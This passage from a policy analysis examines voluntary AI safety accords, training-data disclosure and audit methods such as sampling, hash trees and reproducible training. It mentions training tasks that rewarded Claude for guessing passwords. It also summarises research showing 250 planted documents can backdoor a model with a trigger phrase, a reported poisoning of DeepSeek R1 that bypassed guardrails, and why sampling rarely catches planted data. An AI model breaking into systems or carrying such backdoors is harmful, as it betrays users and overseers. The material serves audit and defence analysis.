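A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had previously promised to. Crediting the accord with all of its signatories' safety work would repeat the mistake of crediting 33/50 with cuts that firms had made before it began.

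The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
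| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because by January anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract, and the accord sets no date for the auditor to start or finish. When the chemical industry's association made certification compulsory, it did set a date by which members had to complete their first audits. The accord's wording on the board meeting is softer, since the companies only "will aim" to hold one, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

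### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor will see

Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays the bill, which is the arrangement that produced many false passes in Gujarat. The published terms include no central fund for paying auditors, no random assignment of auditors to companies, and no requirement that anyone repeat an auditor's tests.

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, also complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit an AI company, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the same firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the worst risks, and still announce a favorable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' work.

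These are sensible proposals, but Schellman has a commercial interest in them. More demand for audits would bring it customers, and qualification rules could keep out cheaper competitors. The proposals would also still let a developer choose its auditor and drop one it finds too strict. Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and certification did not stop them from filing false reports.

It is also unclear whether these auditors will look at training inputs. The accord covers monitoring "during training," but it doesn't name training data. An auditor could reasonably ask about practice tasks that teach a model to break into systems, since the accord covers that behavior. If Anthropic's outside auditor had been in place when some practice tasks rewarded Claude for guessing passwords, it could have argued that those tasks were within its scope. An auditor would have a much weaker case for asking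 whether a developer obtained its documents lawfully or disclosed all its datasets.

A company can settle such questions in its own favor. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines don't change this. They call for controls that monitor the alignment of models, which a company could provide by testing how finished models behave, without opening its training records.

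Anthropic has made a broader promise on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, commits the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training pipelines as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access but not their authority, because Anthropic could end their access, while a bank can't send its supervisors away.

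The essay also calls on governments to require the same of other developers. That would make the industry easier to check and spare Anthropic a burden that its competitors avoid.

### The threat of a law

According to the 2026 accord, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," and the companies promised to take the steps in any case. Zuckerberg called it a start. But the industry helped write the accord at a time of public anxiety about AI, so it could also be an attempt to preempt a stricter law. Trump further weakened the threat of legislation on the day he signed, when he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

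Congress could still act, and a company that expects some regulation has good reason to help write it. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put forward a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the same week, which would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones.

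*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three stronger proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None had become law. Democrats had just won control of both houses of Congress for 2027, which made legislation more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

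The government already has some power over releases. PPC Land reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. Seventeen months earlier, President Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results. The new review is not fully voluntary in practice. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that, later that June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic released them again on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request.

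For a developer, losing its best product for several weeks is a much larger penalty than bad publicity. But that penalty encourages audits only if the company believes good audits would help it avoid the loss. In Dawson and Segerson's theory, firms know exactly what result will let them avoid the tax. AI companies know much less about what would lead the government to stop a release, and no public information links that decision to the quality of their audits. An explicit threat may even be counterproductive. In Short and Toffel's study, facilities that promised to police themselves under such a threat were less likely to do it.

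### Will competition wear the pledges down?

Supporters of voluntary standards argue that companies can correct them faster than a legislature can amend a law. If Congress had written Anthropic's 2023 capability thresholds into law, for example, developers might still be running tests that no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Shrikanth Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including work on making models safer.

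Voluntary standards can also prepare the way for laws. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, as several companies were already doing voluntarily. GovAI, a research organization, likewise treats the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these laws. Legislators could see that publishing a framework was practical because companies had already done it.

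However, the laws preserved mainly the duty to have and publish a framework. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and to explain any important change, but the company decides most of what the framework contains. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after that law took effect. OpenAI now has a separate framework that explains how it meets the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can relax those extra practices more easily because no law requires them.

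Critics think competition will erode any pledge that would make a company lose its lead, unless someone outside the company can block a release. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. In Bova et al.'s model of the race, companies break a promise to work safely when nothing enforces it, which supports the critics' view. As the critics would expect, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all changed their safety frameworks so that some safeguards depend on what competitors do.

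Some AI executives largely agree with the critics. Anthropic's policy states that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that transparency laws and similar modest measures "are not enough." These statements are more persuasive than praise for self-regulation would be, because they invite outsiders to constrain the company. But established companies can also gain from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow.

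AI companies have loosened or dropped promises that could force them to stop work while a competitor continued. They have kept publishing reports, and some have added outside reviews. These reports and reviews cost money and can be embarrassing, but they rarely delay a product. Based on this history, a developer is more likely to keep letting an auditor read its data records than to hold back a model because the auditor found a problem.

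There are exceptions. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model." No law is known to have required the halt. But it came the day before the White House meeting and a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach became public, when releasing an unsafe model would have been especially damaging to OpenAI. It would be stronger evidence of voluntary restraint if a company held back a model for months when AI safety was not in the news, while a competitor sold one just as good.

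## What developers disclose about training data, and what they gain or lose by it

The leading AI developers publish very little about their training data, even though AI companies have been more willing to publish reports than to delay products. At least one developer used to publish more. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) reports that OpenAI disclosed the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but released no such information about GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave competition and safety as the reasons.

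### What the Transparency Index found

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored how much developers disclose about their foundation models, which people can adapt to many tasks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 are "upstream" indicators about what goes into a model, and 20 of those concern data. These data indicators include whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data, whether it tells users that it trains on their conversations, and whether any outside party has direct access to the data.

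Companies earned an average of 9.2 of the 34 upstream points. IBM earned all 34, which raised the average, and the median was only 6. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned no more than 3 points each, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The only upstream indicator a large majority of companies satisfied was naming their supplier of computing power.

The average total score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The drop in 2025 is weak evidence that companies disclosed less, because the researchers rewrote the test that year. They left only nine indicators unchanged and replaced more than half, often because the old ones gave credit for useless answers. A company could therefore have disclosed as much as the year before and still lost points.

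Participation is better evidence of a decline. In 2024 the researchers asked 19 companies to submit transparency reports, and 14 did. In 2025 they asked 23, and only seven did. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined to take part. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business with corporate customers, and a third said its staff were too busy.

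All five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the study ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one. If so, an index can discourage companies from disclosing very little without giving them much reason to disclose more. The Index measures only what companies disclose, not whether it is true. The models it covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, are no longer current.

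### Voluntary programs for training data

The voluntary program with the most prominent members deals with child sexual abuse material. In April 2024 the child-protection non-profit Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, launched principles called Safety by Design. Companies that adopt them agree, among other things, to keep such material out of their training data. Thorn (2025) lists 11 companies that have joined, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but not xAI.

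Members also promised to publish their progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every member report quarterly, but *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) lists only three that do: Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, all far smaller than Google or OpenAI. Others agreed only to annual reports. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) explains that companies could choose how to report, and that some with existing transparency reports relied on those. This flexibility probably helped attract large members, but it makes their progress hard to compare. Companies also report on themselves, and they can't report images that their own filters missed.

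Outsiders have found child sexual abuse images in training data when the data was public. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed images among the links in LAION-5B, which developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The organization behind LAION-5B took it offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Outsiders cannot run the same search on the leading companies' private datasets.

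Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded by the former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies models whose developers don't use copyrighted work without a license. Most of its first nine certificates, issued in January 2024, went to companies that make music generators. Developers that rely on fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, can't qualify. This excludes the developers of the leading chatbots, because they train on web pages without asking each owner. Fairly Trained reviews a written application, so a dishonest applicant might get through. Like TRUSTe, it earns fees from the companies it certifies.

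The certificate lets a buyer find a developer that says it licenses its data. There is less reason to think it has changed how any developer gets data, because most of the early members had built their businesses on licensing before the certificate existed.

The Data and Trust Alliance's provenance standards give companies a common form for recording where their data comes from, but a company can adopt them without any outsider certifying that it fills in the form correctly. Most of the companies that developed the standards were large users of data, such as Walmart, Pfizer and Mastercard. IBM also took part, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. IBM reported that the standards helped it clear datasets for training more quickly. A company that saves time this way has a reason to keep using the form even if no customer asks to see it.

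### The European summaries

The EU's AI Act made disclosure mandatory. Since August 2, 2025, anyone releasing a new general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* describes the official template, which covers the types and amounts of data, the main public datasets, licensed and scraped material, user data, synthetic data, and the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. The summary is narrative rather than technical, to protect trade secrets.

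For the first year, the European Commission had no power to enforce the duty to publish a summary of training data. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they could find no summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Of the five summaries they graded, mostly from small open-source teams, only Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. They argue that the large companies could certainly produce a good summary, since small teams had done so.

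The large companies began to file as enforcement came closer:

| When someone looked | Summaries found | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | A handful | None from OpenAI, Google or xAI |
| Mid-2026 | 11 models from 7 developers | OpenAI, Google and Meta had filed; Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not |
| August 7, 2026 | 39, with 20 apparently missing | Most had filed for some models |
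| Late 2026 | 80, with 46 apparently missing | All six had filed for some models |

(The mid-2026 count comes from Maynard, who collects the summaries on a personal website. The last two come from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work.)

The number of summaries doubled after August, but the share of models without one hardly changed, going from 34 percent in August to 37 percent in late 2026. This is partly because the Lab kept adding models to its list. It may also have missed some summaries, which it says are very hard to find. Google had the most models listed as missing a summary, with 14. IBM had four, although it had earned every upstream point in the Transparency Index, so a company can be open with its customers and still not file the summaries the EU requires.

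The summaries also disclose little. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, though the template asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its many versions. Some wording was noncommittal, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a given method to filter illegal content. The summary for xAI's Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. xAI may still have removed it, but the template explicitly asks about illegal content, and xAI has not made the Thorn pledge either.

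The Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists the results, a few of which are below:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| FIBO (Bria) | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
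| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

These are the Lab's own grades, not legal rulings, and its researchers have campaigned for more disclosure. But the gap between the Swiss summary and the American ones is too wide for strict grading to explain. Bria, which makes image generators, was one of the first companies Fairly Trained certified. A company that licenses its images can describe them in detail without helping anyone sue it.

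The EU's AI Office has begun enforcement. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, after a year of very cooperative supervision, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, choosing those that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions. The Commission can eventually fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual revenue.

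The Commission will not audit developers' training data. The European Commission's *Recital 108* says that the AI Office should monitor whether a developer has published its summary, without checking the training data work by work. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that the Commission can act on complaints. But a complaint needs some evidence, and the vaguest summaries provide the least. A developer can therefore expect regulators to notice a missing summary, but has much less reason to expect them to notice a false one.

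### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues argue that laws like these rest on three fallacies, each about a step between writing a disclosure rule and protecting someone with it.

The "specification gap" is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. For example, a statement that the training data includes copyrighted material doesn't help a novelist find out whether a developer trained on her book. She needs a way to submit the text and get a yes or no answer.

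| Question | What the laws provide | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on my book? | A general statement about copyrighted data | A search of the dataset for that book |
| Is my personal information in the data? | A general statement about personal data | A search for that information |
| Does the data represent people like me? | A description of the sources | A large random sample, or all of the data |

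Shen and colleagues found no law requiring developers to answer searches of this kind. The searches would be costly and could reveal how a company builds its datasets.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post information about their data sources, copyrighted and personal material, purchases and licenses, and use of synthetic data. But it names no agency to enforce this, sets no standard format and doesn't mention audits. Shen and colleagues expect that the state's attorney general would have to enforce it through a general law against unfair competition, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens can sue only if the missing disclosure caused them to lose money. An author who objects to a developer training on their work would do better to bring a copyright case.

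Nutrition labels, which inspired much of the campaign for AI data disclosure, show that a legal disclosure requirement can weaken over time, just as a voluntary one can. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled food products and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling altogether, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Companies kept printing the labels, so counting the packages that carried them would not have revealed the problem.

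Competitors sometimes try to police each other's claims when no regulator does. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola, alleging that the label on one of Coca-Cola's drinks misled buyers about its pomegranate content. The US Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2014, but a jury later found for Coca-Cola. POM could at least buy the drink and test it, whereas AI developers can't inspect a rival's training data.

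The "impact gap" is the difference between publishing information and changing what companies do. Most people don't read disclosures, and those who do may be unable to act on them. If courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, an author who learns that a developer used her book still has no claim. Better data doesn't guarantee a better model either. A developer can correct for an unrepresentative dataset by giving some examples more weight during training, and a model trained on a representative dataset can still be biased.

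This argument is a good reason to doubt that today's summaries directly protect authors or users, but a weaker reason to abandon them. Maynard thinks their value, if any, comes from comparing them, and the Lab's comparisons have already given the AI Office a list of missing documents. Weak disclosures can also lead to stronger rules. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that the Commission is reviewing whether copyright holders get enough information about training data and may propose a new law in early 2027.

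### What each check is worth to the developer

A developer may check its training data without being asked if it has nothing to fear from the results. Some checks benefit the developer enough to justify the effort, while others mainly produce evidence that people could use against it. The judgments in the table are rough because no study has measured these gains and losses across developers.

| What the auditor looks for | Main gain to the developer | Main risk to the developer |
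|---|---|---|
| Duplicated or low-quality text | A better model for the same money | Rivals learn its methods |
| Planted material | Avoids a model that misbehaves | Embarrassment |
| Test questions in the training data | Knows how good the model really is | Lower published scores |
| Child sexual abuse material | Avoids a crime and a scandal | Proof that it held the material |
| Unlicensed copyrighted work | Early warning of claims | Evidence for lawsuits |
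| Personal data | Early warning of complaints | Fines and demands for deletion |
| Text from rivals' models | Little | Claims that it broke a contract |

The benefit of removing duplicates is the best documented. In 2021 Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, most of them at Google, examined several standard datasets and found a 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in one of them. Models they trained without the duplicates reproduced memorized text about a tenth as often as models trained with them, and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. A company would want those results whether or not it had joined a program. Removing duplicates also makes a model less likely to repeat a copyrighted passage word for word.

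It is less certain that developers will voluntarily search their training data for planted material. A developer bears much of the damage if an attacker's hidden phrase makes its product misbehave, so it has good reason to look. But an attack that nobody triggers does the company no harm, and a search that finds nothing might mean either that the data is clean or that the attacker was careful. Managers may therefore spend less on searching than they would if they could see its benefits. An attack also harms users, and a company has no reason to count all of their losses as its own.

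A developer may want to check whether its training data contains questions and answers from standard tests, but not want to publish the result. A model trained on them can score well by memorizing the answers, so the developer needs the check to tell whether its research is working. But developers also advertise their models' test scores, and publishing the overlap would make those scores less impressive. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

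Copyright checks have the most money at stake. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. So the case depended on where the files came from, which a provenance record shows.

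A provenance record could have saved Anthropic a great deal of money if the company had acted on it early enough. Buying 500,000 books at $20 each would have cost about $10 million. But once a company has pirated files, an accurate record of them mostly helps the people suing it. Developers with clean data therefore gain from a provenance audit, while those with a doubtful past have reason to avoid one. If audits were voluntary, the developers whose data most needed checking would be the least likely to volunteer. The reverse happened with Responsible Care, where the companies that most needed checking were more likely to join because at first no audit could expose them.

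Shen and colleagues make the same point about disclosure laws, arguing that a developer may rationally prefer the penalty for staying silent to the lawsuits that could follow an honest answer. If full disclosure raised the chance of another $1.5 billion settlement by only two in a million, the added risk would cost the developer $3,000 on average, more than California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

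The European fine can make disclosure less expensive than withholding information. Suppose a company has revenue of $30 billion and faces a maximum fine of $900 million, and full disclosure would add ten percentage points to its chance of a $1.5 billion settlement. Disclosure would have an expected cost of $150 million, so the company does better to disclose if it thinks the chance of the full fine is more than one in six. These figures are invented, but the comparison may help explain why large developers treated the European duty as optional before August 2026 and afterward filed summaries with as little detail as possible.

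European courts may also favor companies that disclose little about their training data. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's highest court on a case that a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, had brought against Google (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) calls it the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach that court. Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He also reasoned that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so better evidence might not have been enough. The court doesn't have to follow his advice, but if it does, publishers will need evidence about training data that the companies hold and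 the public summaries leave out.

Personal data creates similar risks. A person who learns that a model's training data includes her medical history can complain to a privacy regulator or demand that the developer delete the records. A developer that discovers such data may have no good way to fix the problem. It can easily delete a file from a dataset, but Shen and colleagues note that current methods for removing the file's influence from a finished model offer no guarantee about what the model will produce.

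Developers have the least to gain from a check for training text taken from a rival's model. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing ones. A developer that has broken this rule already knows it, and an auditor's report would only help OpenAI prove it. How much it would help is uncertain, because OpenAI also gives users ownership of the output, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects such text. Shen and colleagues suggest that a duty to disclose the source of synthetic data could discourage training on rivals' output. Companies whose models are copied this way would welcome the check much more than the developers who copy them.

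Disclosing nearly any item in the table can reveal trade secrets. Anyone can collect web pages, so much of a developer's advantage comes from which ones it keeps, how it mixes them and what practice tasks it adds. An auditor bound to confidentiality can examine these choices without telling competitors. Confidentiality gives less protection against lawsuits, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, and plaintiffs would have an obvious reason to request an audit report that lists unlicensed books.

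### Do buyers and insurers ask?

Pressure from customers helped enforce safety and environmental standards in clothing factories and among car suppliers, and there are signs of something similar in AI. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) earned about five times as many upstream points as the other nine. Given the overall average, that is roughly 21 points against 4.

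A bank that builds a product on someone else's model has lawyers who ask where the data came from, while most chatbot users don't ask. That probably explains some of the gap, but the average covers only four companies, and IBM accounts for much of it. Companies that focus on business customers may also have used less risky data from the start. But the developers with the most capable models sell to both businesses and consumers, and businesses keep buying from them despite their low scores.

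One reason may be that business customers can get protection without seeing the data. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Adobe promise to cover certain customers' legal costs if someone sues them for copyright infringement over a model's output. A buyer with this protection has less need to read a provenance record. The developer has a stronger reason to check its own data because it will be paying the claims, but it can do so privately.

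Insurers could require AI companies to disclose more before covering them, as the nuclear utilities' insurer does. But in November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An insurer that excludes those claims has no reason to ask for an audit of the training data.

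## What an outside auditor of training inputs can verify

A voluntary program can punish only the shirking it detects. In the six-firm example, a penalty of $5 million was enough when an auditor had a one-in-five chance of catching a shirker. If the chance falls to one in a hundred, the penalty has to be $100 million, ten times the cost of the work, and a member facing it would probably resign. Outsiders currently have little chance of catching a false claim about training data because they can't see the data or the records. Auditors could improve those odds in several ways, some far more expensive than others.

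### Reading documents and drawing samples

The easiest check is to read the developer's filtering policies, licenses and lists of datasets, and to interview the staff who wrote them. An auditor might find a license that expired before the developer used the data, or an invoice for a dataset that is missing from the list. But the developer chooses which documents to hand over. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that in the lightest kind of audit they propose, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value and can't detect intentional concealment. It helps to confirm documents with a third party, such as the publisher that supposedly sold a license. Energy Star officials caught the fake ventilating fan this way.

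An auditor who can open the dataset can test the developer's claims directly. If 1 percent of the records are unlicensed, the chance that 300 randomly chosen records are all licensed is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The auditor therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unlicensed record. That chance is nearly the same whether the dataset has a million records or a billion.

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen records and all are licensed, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the dataset is unlicensed. In a dataset of a billion records, that could still leave almost ten million unlicensed. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the auditor has to trace the rights to about 3,000 records and find that all of them are licensed.

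The auditor also has to choose the sample, using random numbers that the developer can't predict. If a novel and a one-line comment each count as one record, a sample of 300 records may contain no novels, so an auditor who is worried about pirated books should sample the books separately.

Random sampling works much less well for finding planted documents. Suppose an attacker has hidden 250 of them among a billion. A random sample of a million documents has only about a 22 percent chance of containing at least one. Raising that to 95 percent takes about 12 million documents. Reading those at a minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work for one person. The readers would also have to recognize a planted document when they saw it.

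Software can read documents faster than people can, but it raises false alarms. For example, a classifier might catch 90 percent of planted documents and wrongly flag one clean document in a thousand. Run on a billion documents, 250 of them planted, it would flag 225 planted documents and about a million clean ones.

### Where the figure of 250 comes from

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many planted documents it takes to compromise a model. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

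The attack worked with 250 planted documents on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the largest models, the planted text was 0.00016 percent of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

If an attacker needs to plant only a fixed number of documents, their share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows, and a random sample of a given size becomes less likely to contain one. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. If that were true, a random sample of 3,000 documents would contain a planted one about 95 percent of the time, however large the dataset.

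The result doesn't mean that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the planted behavior because it is easy to measure, and more complicated behavior might take more documents. They did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a different planted behavior. The leading models are also much larger than any in the study. But the number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when the researchers tested fine-tuning. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, so a determined auditor could read more of the data.

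At least one attack has happened outside a laboratory. *AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that in 2025 a lone security researcher planted text that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek's R1 and let users bypass its safety guardrails. IAPS recommends combining data audits with tighter security, tests of the finished model, and monitoring of the model in use. It considers all four significantly underdeveloped and doubts that market incentives alone will get the necessary research funded.

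### Sealing a dataset with a hash tree

Sampling is useful only if the developer can't swap the dataset for a cleaner one before the auditor arrives. Cryptographic hash functions can help prevent this with little computation. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good modern function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

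A developer can use hashes to commit itself to a whole dataset. Suppose there are four documents, A, B, C and D:

1. The developer hashes each document, which gives four hashes: a, b, c and d.
2. It joins a to b and hashes the result to get ab. It does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It joins ab to cd and hashes the result. This last hash is the root, and the developer publishes it.

To prove later that C was in the dataset, the developer gives the auditor C, the hash d and the hash ab. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result matches the published root, C was in the dataset when the developer made the commitment, and nobody has altered it since. The auditor doesn't need to read A, B or D. Even with a billion documents, a proof for one of them needs only about 30 hashes.

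The developer publishes the root of the Merkle tree before the auditor picks random positions in the dataset to check. If one of those positions holds an embarrassing document, the developer can't replace it without changing the root. A second team can also recheck the first auditor's work and use the root to confirm that it is looking at the same data.

But a hash tree can't show that the developer left nothing out. If the developer also trained on a fifth document, E, and never put it in the tree, every check on A, B, C and D would still succeed. The developer could even build the tree from one dataset and train the model on another. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses hash trees in a system for valuing training data, and notes that its records establish integrity but don't prove that the training was done correctly.

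A hash tree also cannot show that a record was true to begin with, since a forged license can be hashed just like a real one. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about a weather report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Cryptography can prove that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York.

### Repeating part of the training

An auditor can check whether a model was trained on a given dataset by repeating some of the training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The auditor could start from one checkpoint, train it on the data that was supposedly used next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint.

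Two training runs on the same data rarely match exactly. Computers round their results, so the order of addition affects the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so their results gradually diverge. An auditor therefore has to accept a near match, and a few undisclosed documents might make too little difference to notice.

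The company Gensyn has shown that exact matches are possible. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the company fixed the order of every calculation so that different kinds of chips give identical results. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and learned from 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Training took 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips.

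Gensyn published the dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash of the model's state at each of nearly 81,000 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check whether the hash matches. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and the company used the hashes to confirm that each restart had reproduced the earlier steps.

Replaying the whole training run on one computer isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers check different steps. Together, the volunteers would need to check nearly every step, because an auditor who replayed 1,000 random steps would have about a 1.2 percent chance of catching a developer who had cheated in only one.

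If volunteers checked every step, they would know that nothing outside the published dataset had gone into the run. That would solve the completeness problem for this model, which reading, sampling and hash trees can't do. It would not show that the published data was harmless, because an attacker's 250 documents could still be among the 332 million in the dataset.

By Gensyn's own measurements, training with exact reproducibility was about five times slower than with well-optimized standard software. Partly because of this, the company trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for the OLMo model.

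Training the leading models takes thousands of times more computation than training OPEN-1B, and a developer that trained one five times more slowly would fall behind its competitors. AI companies have been least willing to keep promises that put them at such a disadvantage. OPEN-1B was also only pretrained. To make the later stages of training reproducible, a developer would have to record every human rating, every practice task, and every attempt the model made at those tasks.

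### Proofs that keep the data secret

To replay a training step, an auditor needs access to the data and the model. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer convince an auditor that it had trained a model on a particular dataset without revealing either. Checking such a proof usually takes much less work than repeating the computation, as Allen and colleagues explain, but producing it can take far more.

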